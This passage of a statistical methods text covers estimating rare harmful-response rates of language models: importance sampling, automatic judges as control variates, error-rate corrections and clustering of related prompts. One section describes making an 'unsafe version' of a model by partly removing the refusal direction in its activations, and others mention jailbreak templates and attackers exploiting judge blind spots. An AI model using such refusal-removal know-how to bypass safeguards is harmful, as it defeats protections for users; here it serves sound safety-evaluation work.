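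Better sampling reduces only sampling error. Dobi and colleagues report that, in many policy areas, changes in the mix of content and in how the labeller interprets the policy cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. False alarms are a particular problem when harm is very rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful, a true rate of 1 per 10,000 will look like about 11 per 10,000. In the worked example, the 7,691 unflagged responses would produce about eight false alarms, compared with 0.08 real cases. A second review of every response marked harmful would take little time and remove most of the false alarms. Correcting an automatic judge's errors takes more work, and the next section explains how.

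### Harmful responses that are rare for a single prompt

A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that one prompt in 10,000 always draws a harmful response, or that every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing one. In the first case, a risk score for prompts helps because some prompts are riskier than others. In the second, all prompts are equally risky, so no classifier that sees only the prompt can reduce the variance.

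Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. Angell and colleagues found that moving from greedy decoding to 10,000 random responses raised the share of requests that drew a harmful response from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Both increases were smaller than the one described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeated sampling can also reverse the ranking of two models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more once each model had about 1,000 attempts per request.

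The probability that a prompt produces a harmful response matters even when it is small, because users can ask again and the chance of harm adds up over repeated attempts. But measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of responses per prompt.

Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling over responses. They make an unsafe version of the model and draw responses from it. Let $m(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $u(y \mid x)$ the probability under the unsafe version. From $k$ responses, the estimated probability of harm is

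$$\hat Q(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{m(y_i \mid x)}{u(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

The unsafe version is made by finding the direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is linked to refusal, then partly removing it while the model is running. This requires no retraining.

The weight of a response is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each word fragment, so small differences compound quickly. If the original model gives each of 200 fragments a probability 5% higher than the unsafe version does, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. To control this, Angell and colleagues can remove only part of the refusal direction, blend the two models' predictions, or let the unsafe version write only the opening and have the original model finish the response. After the switch, the two probabilities are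 the same, so the remaining fragments don't affect the weight. An automated search using a tenth of the requests picks the combination that should give the lowest variance.

With 1,000 responses per request, the method's estimates mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 responses. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than brute force, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. This experiment measured harmful AI output, as labelled by a judge model, unlike the tests of accuracy above. The method also worked for estimating how often models flattered users or made up facts.

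The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. The comparison also left out requests that produced no harmful responses in 10,000 brute-force samples, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and these depend entirely on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harmful response as the original model would.

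A single request is also a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about 1 in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. Repeated responses to one prompt are therefore not independent evidence about the overall harm rate, and an evaluator usually learns more about that rate from one response to each of many prompts than from many responses to a few.

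The per-request estimates can still help predict the worst case among future requests. If a share $F(\tau)$ of requests has a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a harm probability above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. Estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because random splitting put rewordings of the same original request in both groups.

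### Failures too rare for a million conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, points out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. It suggests using stratified sampling to make such failures more likely to appear, then correcting for the resulting bias, but leaves this to future work.

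The evaluator would have to oversample risky conversations before generating the new model's responses, because choosing among existing responses can't reveal a failure that never occurred. Even then, failures outside the flagged conversations would limit the benefit. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of conversations, and these contain 90% of the failures. With 1 million simulated responses and perfect grading, Neyman allocation would lower the relative error from 316% to 109%, which is still too high to be useful. If the flagged conversations contained 99% of the failures, the relative error would be 42%. The OpenAI study also warns that a new model may fail in ways that old conversations don't trigger, for example when it has new tools. Reweighting can't recover those failures because they have no chance of being sampled.

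The closest later work appears to be *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which cites this limit of OpenAI's method and instead reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The method draws random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, makes variations on them, and repeats. The estimated probability of the rare event is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages and 30% of the final group reach the target, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 10,000.

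Eshra and colleagues applied this method to very long responses from twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to repetitive responses from the ten open-weight ones. Some estimates took as few as 200 responses. But the prompts are strings of word fragments generated from random numbers, and the researchers say that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the rare event. Response length does, but a model that refuses 9,999 times and complies once may give no sign of getting closer to complying.

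For still rarer events, a search may find nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The events were unrelated to harm; each was a particular word or word fragment appearing as the model's top prediction. For the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often failed to find any input that triggered them, so it returned an estimate of zero.

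Parulekar and Liu avoid many of these zeros by searching over the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Their method was usually the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A safety evaluator may well prefer overestimates, but should then report the result as a cautious estimate, not an unbiased one.

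## Using an automatic judge as a control variate

A risk score helps an evaluator choose which responses to label, and an automatic judge can also help after labelling by showing whether the labelled responses were more or less harmful than average. Running the judge on every response costs little, but a harm rate based only on its labels would include its errors. The evaluator therefore has humans label a random subset, measures the gap between the human and judge harm rates on that subset, and corrects the judge's overall rate by that gap.

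Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. It labels all 40,000 responses from the first example, where the true harm rate is 10%, and flags 10.4% of them. Reviewers label a random 900 and find 99 harmful, or 11.0%. The judge flags 102 of the same 900, or 11.3%. The judge's rate on these responses is 0.33 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 10.4% minus 0.33 points, or about 10.1%. The reviewers' labels alone would have given 11.0%. The judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that harmful responses were overrepresented in the sample.

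### The best coefficient and the variance it leaves

Write $h$ for the human label and $J$ for the judge's label, each 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Let $\bar h$ and $\bar J$ be their averages over the $n$ responses that humans labelled, and $\bar J_{\text{all}}$ the judge's average over all $N$ responses. The control variate estimate is

$$\hat R_{\text{cv}} = \bar h - b\left(\bar J - \bar J_{\text{all}}\right).$$

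The coefficient $b$ sets the strength of the correction. With $b=0$ the evaluator ignores the judge, and $b=1$ gives the calculation above. The estimate is unbiased for any $b$ fixed in advance, even with a very poor judge, because the judge's average over a random subset equals, in expectation, its average over all responses.

If $N$ is much larger than $n$, then $\bar J_{\text{all}}$ is practically a constant. With $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_J^2$ for the variances of single labels and $C$ for their covariance,

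$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{cv}}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_h^2 - 2bC + b^2\sigma_J^2\right).$$

This is a quadratic in $b$, with its minimum at $b^* = C/\sigma_J^2$. Substituting that value gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{cv}}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_h^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_J^2}\right) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n},$$

where $\rho = C/(\sigma_h\sigma_J)$ is the correlation between human and judge labels. The evaluator can reach the precision of $n$ human labels with only $(1-\rho^2)n$ of them, so the share of human labels saved is $\rho^2$. Any coefficient between 0 and $2b^*$ reduces the variance, and one outside that range increases it.

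With a limited number of judge labels, the factor becomes $1-\rho^2(1-n/N)$. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.85 and $n/N$ is about 2%, so the standard error falls from 1 point to 0.41. Without the judge, reviewers would have to label about 5,400 responses to get the same standard error. If the judge labels only the responses that humans also label, then $n=N$ and the judge doesn't reduce the standard error.

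In practice the evaluator estimates $b^*$ from the human-labelled responses, which introduces a small bias. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) show in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the standard error, so it is of little concern for common harms. But when the harm rate is 0.1%, roughly four in ten samples of 900 responses contain no harmful response, and in those samples the estimated coefficient and the estimated harm rate are both zero.

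### Prediction-powered inference and the difference estimator

In machine learning, this method is better known as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For an average, PPI is the estimate above with $b=1$, but it also covers other quantities, such as regression coefficients. A later version, PPI++, sets $b$ using the data.

Survey statisticians had both versions long before. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the first to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976, who considered a population with a prediction for every member and the true value only for a sample. Their difference estimator is

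$$\hat R_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(h_i-J_i),$$

where $S$ is the sample. The version with a fitted coefficient is the generalized regression estimator. In both, the random sampling makes the estimate trustworthy, whether or not the predictions are any good.

The predictions must be independent of the labels used to correct them. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) notes that PPI can fail when the labels that train the predictor overlap with those that correct it. A judge fine-tuned on the 900 human labels could reproduce all of them and still err on the other 39,100 responses. The measured gap would then be zero, so the correction would not account for those errors.

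### Why an accurate judge saves little when harm is rare

Let $s$ be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and $f$ the share of safe responses that it flags. With a harm rate of $p$, the judge flags a share $q = sp + f(1-p)$ of all responses. The covariance is $ps - pq = p(1-p)(s-f)$, so

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)(s-f)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

The next table applies this to the example judge, with $s=0.95$ and $f=0.01$, assuming plentiful judge labels. The last column gives the variance as a multiple of the variance from human labels alone.

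| Harm rate | Share flagged | Flagged responses that are harmful | Best coefficient | Human labels saved | Variance with a coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.8% | 96% | 0.95 | 89% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 91% | 0.91 | 85% | 0.16 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 49% | 0.49 | 46% | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.09 | 8% | 9.95 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but false alarms make up a larger share of its flags as harm becomes rarer. Among 100,000 responses with a harm rate of 0.1%, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 safe ones. If it flags unusually many responses in the human sample, the extra flags are probably false alarms, which don't indicate how much harm the sample contains.

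For rare harm, $\rho^2$ is close to the share of harmful responses the judge catches times the share of its flagged responses that are harmful. At a harm rate of 0.1%, catching every harmful response would increase the example judge's savings only from 8% of the labels to 9%. To save half the labels, the example judge would have to flag only about 1 in 1,200 safe responses instead of 1 in 100.

The last column shows the risk of plain PPI, which uses a coefficient of 1. This coefficient is nearly ideal when a fifth of responses are harmful, but it multiplies the variance by ten when only 0.1% are. It can also produce a negative estimate of the harm rate. A safe rule is to use a coefficient of 1 only if well over half of the flagged responses are truly harmful.

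The same judge is far more useful for choosing which responses to label. With flagged and unflagged responses as strata and Neyman allocation between them, the variance relative to random sampling has much the same form as for a risk classifier:

$$\left(\sqrt{sf}+\sqrt{(1-s)(1-f)}\right)^2.$$

The formula no longer depends on the harm rate. Its value for the example judge is 0.10, so using the judge to guide sampling saves 90% of the labels whether harm is common or rare. At a harm rate of 0.1%, using the judge as a control variate saves 8%. The earlier warning about missed harm still applies. With 900 labels, the sample of unflagged responses would contain a missed harm only about 3% of the time, so the calculated standard error would usually be too small.

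Combining the control variate with post-stratification on the judge's verdicts adds little. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the control variate estimate with a fitted coefficient is identical to a post-stratified estimate with flagged and unflagged responses as the categories.

### Savings in practice

Chaganty and colleagues tested control variates before language models were good enough to act as judges. They collected about 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers, and paired them with automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Even if the human labels contain no noise, halving the labelling requires a correlation of about 0.71 ($\rho^2 = 0.5$). For one question-answering system the correlation was 0.31, which limits the reduction to about 10%. The actual reductions were 7% to 13%.

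Language models have done somewhat better. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one model's response to another's. On data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two responses, GPT-4 and a much smaller judge with 8 billion parameters each reduced the number of human labels needed by 12.2% on average. Another judge of that smaller size saved 8.3% without fine-tuning and 24.8% after fine-tuning on human preferences. The fine-tuning data for each test left out the model being tested, so the judge was not simply repeating labels it had seen.

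Savings of 12.2% and 24.8% correspond to correlations of only about 0.35 and 0.50. The same judges gave win rates with large errors when used alone, but they still reduced the error of the human estimate. Zhou and colleagues found that $\rho^2$ predicted the observed saving almost perfectly, so an evaluator can label a small sample first to estimate $\rho^2$ and find out whether the judge is worth using.

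Judges may correlate more closely with human labels of harm than with human preferences, because people often disagree about which of two acceptable responses is better. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that process audio, compares its judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that humans called unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they called safe. The correlation is 0.82, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 68%. But humans labeled 37% of those responses unsafe. If the harm rate were 1% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the reduction would be about 6%.

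### A separate correction for each category

A judge may be more reliable on some kinds of request than others. In the earlier example, fraud makes up 80% of the target and has a harm rate of 5%, while weapons make up 20% and have a rate of 30%. Suppose the judge flags 95% of harmful responses in both categories. It also flags 1% of safe fraud responses, but 15% of safe weapons responses, because harmless text about weapons often looks dangerous.

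Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, correct each category separately and then combine the results by weight:

$$\hat R_{\text{strat}} = \sum_k W_k\left[\bar h_k - b_k\left(\bar J_k - \bar J_{\text{all},k}\right)\right].$$

Each category gets its own coefficient, so the evaluator can lean on the judge where it is reliable. The division of human labels changes too. The correction leaves a standard deviation of $\sigma_k\sqrt{1-\rho_k^2}$ in category $k$, and this replaces $\sigma_k$ in Neyman's rule. Here are the standard errors for 900 human labels and plentiful judge labels:

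| Method | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 1.00 points |
| Best division between categories, human labels only | 0.89 points |
| Random sample, with the judge | 0.55 points |
| Proportional division, with the judge and separate coefficients | 0.54 points |
| Best division, with the judge and separate coefficients | 0.47 points |

The judge accounts for most of the improvement. Separate coefficients alone add very little, but dividing the labels according to the judge's reliability helps noticeably. The weapons category gets 383 of the 900 labels, up from 310 without a judge, because the judge is less informative there. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that dividing labels this way saves the most when the judge's reliability varies widely between strata and the stratum where it is most reliable is large.

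Fisch and colleagues tested their method on 2,727 machine-written summaries, estimating how often the source document supported the summary. They divided the summaries into ten strata by the judge's score. With 300 human labels, the method gave an interval about as narrow as a plain random sample gave with 600. It also beat unstratified PPI++. The researchers note that their coverage guarantees hold only for large samples.

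They did not compare their method with strata alone, so the result doesn't show how much the correction contributed. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried to separate the effects of strata and correction. They used three sets of human preference data and 19 question-answering systems, and had humans label a quarter of the items. In the preference data, dividing items into ten strata by judge score cut the mean squared error by 7% to 38% without any correction. Correction without score strata cut it by almost as much, 5% to 38%. Across all the datasets, adding the best possible linear correction to ten strata removed only another 1.00% to 5.27%. When the researchers had to estimate a separate coefficient for each stratum of the preference data, the correction increased the error by 3% to 9%.

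Using the judge's confidence to decide how many labels each stratum received was riskier. Across the 19 question-answering systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one of the worst cases, the top stratum received 5 labels instead of 25 because the judge's confidence was almost 100% for every answer in it, although humans accepted only 77% of those answers.

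Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and no correction. This is sensible advice for common outcomes like those in these datasets, but not for rare harm, where proportional sampling saves almost nothing.

### Combining the judge with active testing

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add a control variate to the active testing described in the previous section. In place of each observed loss $\ell_i$, a measure of the tested model's error, their estimator uses

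$$\ell_i - \lambda\left(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R\right).$$

Here $\tilde\ell_i$ is the loss according to a predictor that takes little compute, $\tilde R$ is the average of $\tilde\ell_i$ over the whole pool, and $\lambda$ corresponds to $b$. The subtracted term averages to zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for a fixed $\lambda$.

The new method also prioritises items whose corrected loss is probably far from zero, rather than items where the model probably made a large error, because the former contribute most to the remaining variance. An item with a large error is therefore less worth labelling if the predictor already accounts for that error.

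With 500 labels, the method usually had a lower median squared error than random sampling or ordinary active testing on four tabular datasets and two image datasets. Using the new estimator and the new way of choosing items together worked better than using either alone. On one image dataset, the version with $\lambda=1$ was no better than random sampling.

The researchers did not test the method on language models or harm rates, and their default coefficients could work poorly there. They suggest $\lambda=1$ or $\lambda=\tfrac12$, assuming that predicted and true losses vary by similar amounts. But at a harm rate of 0.1%, the example judge's labels have 11 times the variance of the human labels. Under random sampling, a coefficient of $\tfrac12$ would nearly triple the variance of the estimate. The method can also estimate $\lambda$ as labels arrive, but when harm is rare, it would have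 few harmful cases to estimate it from.

### Correcting with known error rates

The Rogan–Gladen method, which comes from medical testing, works backwards from the judge's error rates. Since the judge flags a share $q = sp+f(1-p)$ of responses, solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In the first example, this gives $(0.104-0.01)/0.94 = 10\%$, which is correct. With this method, an evaluator could measure $s$ and $f$ once and then test new models without human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that such reuse assumes the judge makes the same errors on every model. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when $s-f$ is small.

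The method needs a very accurate value of $f$ when harm is rare. Suppose the harm rate is 0.1% and the evaluator believes the judge flags 1.0% of safe responses, when it really flags 1.2%. The formula then gives a harm rate of 0.31%, about three times the true rate. Measuring $f$ on 900 responses gives a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points, which is more than three times the harm rate. In that case, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and use the 900 human labels directly.

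*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that Rogan–Gladen is never more precise than PPI in large samples when both estimate their corrections from the same human labels. PPI with the best coefficient is more precise still. The paper also compares the methods on preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for a random tenth of the roughly 400 to 500 comparisons per pair. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Intervals based on the judge alone were narrow, but in some cases they never contained the true rate.

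Their estimates of the judges' errors also varied with the models being compared. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human in 74% of the cases where people preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude, but in only 44% of those where they preferred Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 labelled comparisons, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Fixed error rates add useful information only if the evaluator has good reason to trust them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the harm rate without fixing the error rates, using constraints on how bad the judge can be. Correct constraints make the estimate more precise, but wrong ones can bias it.

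Published error rates may also have the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, but both are shares of all 270 responses checked. The paper's other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and flagged about 13% of the safe ones. An evaluator who put 3.7% into the Rogan–Gladen formula would seriously overestimate a low harm rate.

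### Testing whether harm is below a threshold

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether the harm rate is below a limit $\alpha$. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, translate the limit into a limit on the share of responses that the judge flags:

$$\alpha' = f + (s-f)\alpha.$$

They then subtract a margin to allow for random variation in the judge's sample and uncertainty about $s$ and $f$. The model passes only if the judge's flag rate is below the resulting threshold.

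If the limit on the harm rate is 5%, the corresponding limit on the share of responses the example judge flags is 5.7%. Suppose the judge labels 40,000 responses, humans label 900, and 18 of those 900 are harmful. Keeping the risk of wrongly passing a model to 5% then requires a margin of 0.7 points below that limit, so a model passes if the judge flags fewer than 5.0% of its responses. A model with a true harm rate of 2% would have about 2.9% of its responses flagged and would pass easily. About 93% of the variance behind the margin comes from estimating $s$ and $f$, so more judge labels would barely reduce the margin.

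Feng and colleagues also work out when this test is more likely to pass a safe model than a test based on the human labels alone. For a true harm rate of $p$, the condition is

$$(s-f)^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2s(1-s)}{p}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2f(1-f)}{1-p}\right].$$

For the example judge, the left side is 0.88. With a limit of 5% and a true rate of 2%, the right side is 0.77, so the judge helps. With a limit of 2% and a true rate of 1%, the right side is 1.16, so the human labels alone work better.

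In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful responses, tests based on PPI usually detected safe models more often than the method of Feng and colleagues. They accept this loss of power because their method shows how the judge errs. They also warn that the method's normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare or there are very few human labels.

### When the judge errs differently by category

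An error rate averaged over categories can give the right overall harm rate and the wrong rate for every category. In the fraud and weapons example, the judge flags 5.7% of fraud responses and 39.0% of weapons responses. Across both categories, it flags 3.2% of safe responses. Applying that single figure, with $s=0.95$, gives the following:

| | True harm rate | Judge's rate | Corrected with the pooled error rate | Corrected with the category's own error rate |
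|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5.0% | 5.7% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Weapons | 30.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| Overall | 10.0% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The pooled correction nearly halves the fraud rate and does nothing for weapons. Its errors cancel in the total only because the responses used to measure the error rate had the same mix of categories as the target. If the evaluator had measured it on equal numbers of fraud and weapons responses, the pooled false alarm rate would have been 6.9%, and the overall estimate 6.2% instead of 10%.

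PPI has the same problem if the evaluator measures one gap for the whole sample and subtracts it from each category's judge rate. Subtracting the pooled gap of 2.4 points would give estimates of 3.3% for fraud and 36.6% for weapons. Categories can, however, share the coefficient $b$ without causing bias, as long as each has its own random human labels, though a poor coefficient reduces precision.

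Real judges do differ this much. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measures how often 20 judges wrongly flag harmless conversations with AI companions. The rate ranges from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3, and is 26% for GPT-5.4, so we can't infer much about one judge's error rates from another's. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), every judge rated fewer than 10% of the requests about violence as safe, but one judge was an outlier in a second category.

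Evaluators often have to assume that error rates carry over from one group to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether points in different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. It measured the judge's errors on 164 pairs and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, so the study calls applying the same error rates to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". A few dozen human labels from each important category would test such an assumption, but they would reveal only large differences. Attackers who learn what a judge misses can also change its error rates after the evaluator has measured them.

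### Noise in the human labels

So far, the human labels have served as the truth, but reviewers disagree with each other. Chaganty and colleagues split the variance of a human label into $\sigma_{\text{resp}}^2$, the real differences between responses, and $\sigma_{\text{rev}}^2$, the disagreement between reviewers about the same response. With $\rho$ now the correlation between the judge and the average verdict of many reviewers, the variance of the corrected estimate is

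$$\frac{1}{n}\left[(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_{\text{resp}}^2+\sigma_{\text{rev}}^2\right].$$

Even a perfect judge can remove only the first part, because it can't predict which reviewer will see a response or how that reviewer will decide. In some of Chaganty and colleagues' tasks, the two parts were about equal, so halving the labelling would have required a perfect automatic score.

The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.692 on harm labels. If they were equally strict and their disagreements were random, about 69% of the variance in a single label reflected real differences between responses. A perfect judge could then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about 69%.

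Clearer instructions can raise this limit. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to edit a summary until it was good enough, instead of rating it from 1 to 3, disagreement between reviewers fell from 100% of the real variation between summaries to 36%. The higher price of editing, about $0.40 per summary against $0.15 for a rating, offset part of this benefit.

Mistakes that reviewers share are worse than random disagreement. If all the reviewers overlook the same subtle kind of harm, a judge that catches it will appear too strict, and the correction will remove those cases from the estimate. More labels from the same reviewers would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true harm rate.

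## Allowing for prompts that are related to one another

Many safety benchmarks contain thousands of prompts made by rewording a few hundred requests, translating them or wrapping them in jailbreak templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too. Labeling a second version therefore gives the evaluator less information than labeling a new request, and the standard errors calculated so far are too small.

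Prompts can be related in several ways. They may be paraphrases of one original request (the seed), or different requests placed in the same template. One author or model may have written a whole batch, with the same tendencies and gaps throughout. Turns from one conversation share a user, a topic and everything said earlier. Several outputs for one prompt are usually the most alike. An attacker's successive attempts are also related, but because each depends on the response to the one before, correcting for groups is not enough.

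### When the relation matters

If an evaluator runs every prompt in a benchmark and makes a claim only about the harm rate on that benchmark, the paraphrases are part of what is being measured, and the only sampling error comes from the randomness of the model's outputs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this error prediction noise.

Safety claims usually extend beyond the listed prompts to similar requests. For such a claim, 900 prompts made from 90 seeds are a sample of 90 ideas for harmful requests. Experimental psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating a sample of items as if it were the whole population. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that studies make a similar mistake when they take one output as representative of a prompt.

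The usual formula for the standard error needs no correction if the evaluator draws prompts individually at random from a long list and makes a claim only about that list. This holds for the 40,000 prompts in the first example, even if many of them are paraphrases of one another. The formula does need a correction if the evaluator draws whole groups from the list or makes a claim about prompts beyond it.

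### The design effect

Take $G$ groups of $m$ prompts each, so that $n = Gm$. Every label has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, and any two labels in the same group have correlation $\rho$, called the intraclass correlation. Labels from different groups are independent. The sum of the labels in one group includes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2.$$

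Adding up the $G$ groups and dividing by $n^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

For harm rates, $\rho$ measures how much the seeds differ in risk. If each seed has its own harm rate, $\rho$ is the variance of those rates divided by $p(1-p)$. It is 0 if all seeds are equally risky, and 1 if each seed either always or never produces harm.

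Suppose that 900 prompts consist of 90 seeds with 10 paraphrases each, and that $\rho$ is 0.3. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, and the effective sample size is about 243. At a harm rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 1 point to 1.9, and the interval widens from 8–12% to about 6–14%. The loss is equivalent to about 657 labels, compared with a gain of about 80 from proportional allocation in the nine-category example.

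The loss depends on how the evaluator divides the 900 prompts between seeds and paraphrases:

| Seeds × paraphrases | Effective size, $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 × 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 300 × 3 | 750 | 563 | 375 |
| 90 × 10 | 474 | 243 | 123 |
| 30 × 30 | 231 | 93 | 42 |

Adding paraphrases cannot raise the effective sample size above $G/\rho$. With $G = 90$ seeds and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the limit is 300.

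If the groups differ in size, $m$ in the formula becomes $\sum_g m_g^2/n$, where $m_g$ is the size of group $g$, so large groups count heavily. Suppose 800 of 900 prompts are unrelated and the other 100 share one template. With $\rho = 0.3$, the effective sample size is only 209, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate from the 800 alone. Dropping the other 100 is reasonable only if the target distribution does not give that template a ninth of the weight.

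### Clustering in real evaluations

Miller compared ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with clustered ones, which allow for related questions. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, where each group is one maths problem in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects.

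Later studies have found similar or larger effects. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each maintenance rule. The correlation within rules averaged 0.896 across 30 models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when models name individuals in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, about 20 per prompt, and measured a correlation of 0.258 within prompts.

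| Data | Related items | Average group size | Design effect | Nominal size | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions on one passage | 16 | 9.3 | 9,622 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | Translations of one problem | 10 | 3.5 | 2,500 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | Questions on one passage | 3 | 1.2 | 3,498 | about 2,890 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Questions from one rule | 45 | about 40 | about 5,200 | about 130 |
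| *Who Gets Named* | Responses to one prompt | 20 | 5.9 | 2,400 | 407 |

The MGSM result implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem, close to the 0.3 in the worked example. None of these five datasets measures harm, but safety tests provide some evidence. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), two independent runs of the same attack on an unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62 across harmful behaviours. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found that attack success varied much more between prompts than between participants, with estimated variances of 3.67 and 0.43 on the log-odds scale.

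Real traffic may have little clustering. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for repeated prompts made almost no difference in data from Chatbot Arena, because users there rarely enter the same prompt twice. That check covers only identical prompts, so it would miss a jailbreak template that thousands of users had copied and filled in differently.

### Templates shared across categories

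Allowing for related prompts within each category is not enough if the same templates appear in all of them. If a template happens to work unusually well, it raises the estimated harm rate for fraud, weapons and everything else at once. The category estimates are then correlated, and the variance of the overall rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = \sum_k W_k^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_k) + 2\sum_{j<k}W_jW_k\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p_j,\hat p_k).$$

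The stratified formula used so far leaves out the covariances. To see how much they can matter, suppose there are nine equally weighted categories with 100 prompts each and a harm rate of 10%. The evaluator uses the same ten templates in every category, with ten requests per template. Any two prompts that share a template have a correlation of 0.1, even if they are in different categories.

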